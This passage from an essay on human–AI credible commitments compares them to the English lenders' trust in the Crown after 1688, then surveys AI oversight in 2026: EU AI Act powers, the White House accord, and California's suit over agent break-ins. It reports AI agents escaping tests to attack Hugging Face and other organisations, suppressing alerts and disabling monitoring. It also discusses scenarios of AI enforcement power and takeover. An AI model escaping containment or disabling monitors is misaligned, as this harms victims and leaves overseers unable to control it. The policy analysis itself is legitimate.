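Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million by 1697. Some of that growth came from the war, which made the government want to borrow more, and from new taxes, which made it better able to repay. The later Stuarts had also borrowed over a million pounds before they stopped payments in 1672. Still, the rise in debt is hard to explain unless lenders trusted the Crown more than before.

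Parliament could have seized property as the king had. North and Weingast argue that it did not because any seizure needed the agreement of several bodies, including independent courts, and because the administrative machinery that had enforced the king's claims was gone after 1641. Many people would have opposed rebuilding that machinery, since it might grow. AI could make it cheap to rebuild, and it would need far fewer officials who might refuse an order. The settlement also protected owners of wealth, whom Parliament represented, better than other people, as the later enclosures showed.

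### Promises to AIs and promises from them

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans grant rights to AIs while humans are still the stronger side, which puts humans in the king's position. An AI might reasonably ask what would stop a legislature from cancelling those rights in a crisis, when a frightened public, like a king at war, cares little about future trade. A constitutional amendment or a treaty among several countries would make cancellation harder. The English lenders had stronger protection because people like them sat in Parliament and could refuse. The equivalent for AIs would be a veto over changes to their own rights, which would give them a share of enforcement power. Kolt warns that full legal recognition of AIs could backfire, as companies have used their own legal status to bend the law in their favour.

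There may be a way to make the promise more convincing without giving AIs a veto. The government's loans after 1694 went through the Bank of England, and North and Weingast point out that the Bank would have had to stop payment at once if the government had failed to pay it interest. Defaulting on one set of lenders would therefore have damaged an institution the government needed. If AIs kept their money in banks and companies that humans also relied on, seizing it would hurt humans too. But the protection would be weaker if officials could identify AIs' accounts and empty only those.

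If AIs run the police, the courts and the land registries, humans are in the lenders' position and need the AIs to keep a promise. Going by the English case, humans would want a veto over rule changes, judges whom the enforcing AIs could not replace, and control of something those AIs needed, such as electricity or chips. They would also need a believable threat to remove the enforcers, with trained people or rival AIs ready to take over. These safeguards are easiest to arrange at the start. States that no longer needed their people's work or taxes would have less reason to maintain them, and an agreement that held only because humans were stronger when they signed it would give them little protection later.

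### What regulators could do by December 2026

By law, humans still hold all four parts of enforcement, but in practice AI companies do much of the detecting because only they can watch their models during development.

The European Union has the strongest powers aimed specifically at AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the Commission proved one breach in four, the maximum percentage fine would cost a company an average of 0.75 percent of a year's sales per breach, so a breach that earned more than that would still be profitable, though losing the European market could cost far more.

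The Commission's AI Office began by sending formal questions to model makers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security and outside testing, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers fall short, the office can test a model itself.

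It is less clear whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's main duties on safety testing and incident reports apply to models on the market. The rules may therefore not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test, even though it is most dangerous then.

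American states have gone further in this respect. According to Huxiu, California counts the computing power used to retrain a model when deciding which models its law covers, and Illinois's law applies to development as well as release. The main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model. The states reach earlier stages indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly third-party audits. Kolt adds that California's and New York's laws refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That wording avoids the question of whether software can have a guilty mind.

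The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in urging Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. The framework was confidential, so outsiders could not tell what the government was checking.

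On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a company team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the accord sets no common method of testing. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, a problem that financial auditing has never entirely solved.

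Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a first board review by the same date.

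| | EU AI Act | White House accord | A state suing under general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects | The company, and the AI Office by asking or testing | The company and the auditor it hires | Victims, the company, and the state by subpoena |
| Who judges | The Commission, and the EU courts on appeal | The company's own board committee | A judge |
| What sanction follows | A fine or loss of market access | None in law | Court orders, penalties, repayment of profits |
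| Who can change the rules | EU legislators | The signatories | The state legislature |

### How institutions handled the break-ins of 2026

That July, a real case tested these arrangements when experimental OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

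The victim therefore noticed the harm before the company publicly linked its agents to it. Huxiu reports that, according to security experts, OpenAI staff had already seen unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue.

Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, so the model had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case, and Meta has disclosed one of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

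Hugging Face did not publicly try to hold OpenAI responsible. It worked with the company to repair the damage, as Huxiu notes, although a human who had done the same things could have faced several criminal charges. Private law depends on a victim who wants to sue, and a victim that does business with AI companies may prefer not to. Enforcement was therefore left to public authorities.

In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'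 Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

According to the same complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. In a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

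The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but a court might count violations quite differently. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on any of this. Blycha and colleagues see the case as a test of whether AI developers' safeguards are adequate.

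Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers disputed whether the EU AI Act applied. By December, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies, which KultureGeek says arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be one way around the exemption for unreleased models.

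Public authorities in more than one place did act, but nearly everything they knew had come from the companies, which is a fragile basis for enforcement. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an October report from OpenAI that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If agents can do this, even an honest owner may have nothing to report.

The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to report incidents. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 400, and the authorities would discover an unreported one a quarter of the time. Hiding it then costs 100 on average, so a company that cares only about money will report it only if the penalty for reported incidents is below 100. Lowering that penalty would bring in more reports but weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. If inspectors could discover half of all unreported incidents,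 the state could charge up to 200 for reported ones without giving companies a reason to hide them. Better detection therefore lets a regulator penalize reported incidents more heavily, as well as uncover more unreported ones.

### Whether humans have to hold it

Hendrycks considers human control necessary, which is partly why he opposes AI rights. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that human control is not sufficient, which they illustrate with a city ruled by mice. In their view, people can rely on human enforcement only until AIs could defeat it.

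Salib and Goldstein see human power as a helpful second restraint alongside trade. Thompson's models fit this view, because in them people may keep something even when they can't punish theft.

Assadi and Hanson think humans could do without the power to enforce. Alaskans don't need an army that could defeat the other 49 states, and Hanson's retirees don't need to run the police in the country they move to. The English lenders, who also had no army, give this view some support. But they had a say in Parliament, whereas the Cherokee won in the Supreme Court and had nobody to carry out the judgment. An AI society that protected humans without giving them a say would have to treat them more as the other states treat Alaska than as Georgia treated the Cherokee.

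Humans lose little by holding on to enforcement if Assadi is right, and could lose everything by handing it over if Yudkowsky and Soares are. This favors keeping it for as long as possible, but only if waiting is safe, and Salib and Goldstein expect AIs without rights to strike first. If they are right, the human monopoly on force is part of what makes a conflict likely. Humans could reduce that danger by keeping their power but letting independent courts restrain how they use it. However, AIs might not trust those courts, just as James I's lenders rightly did not trust him.
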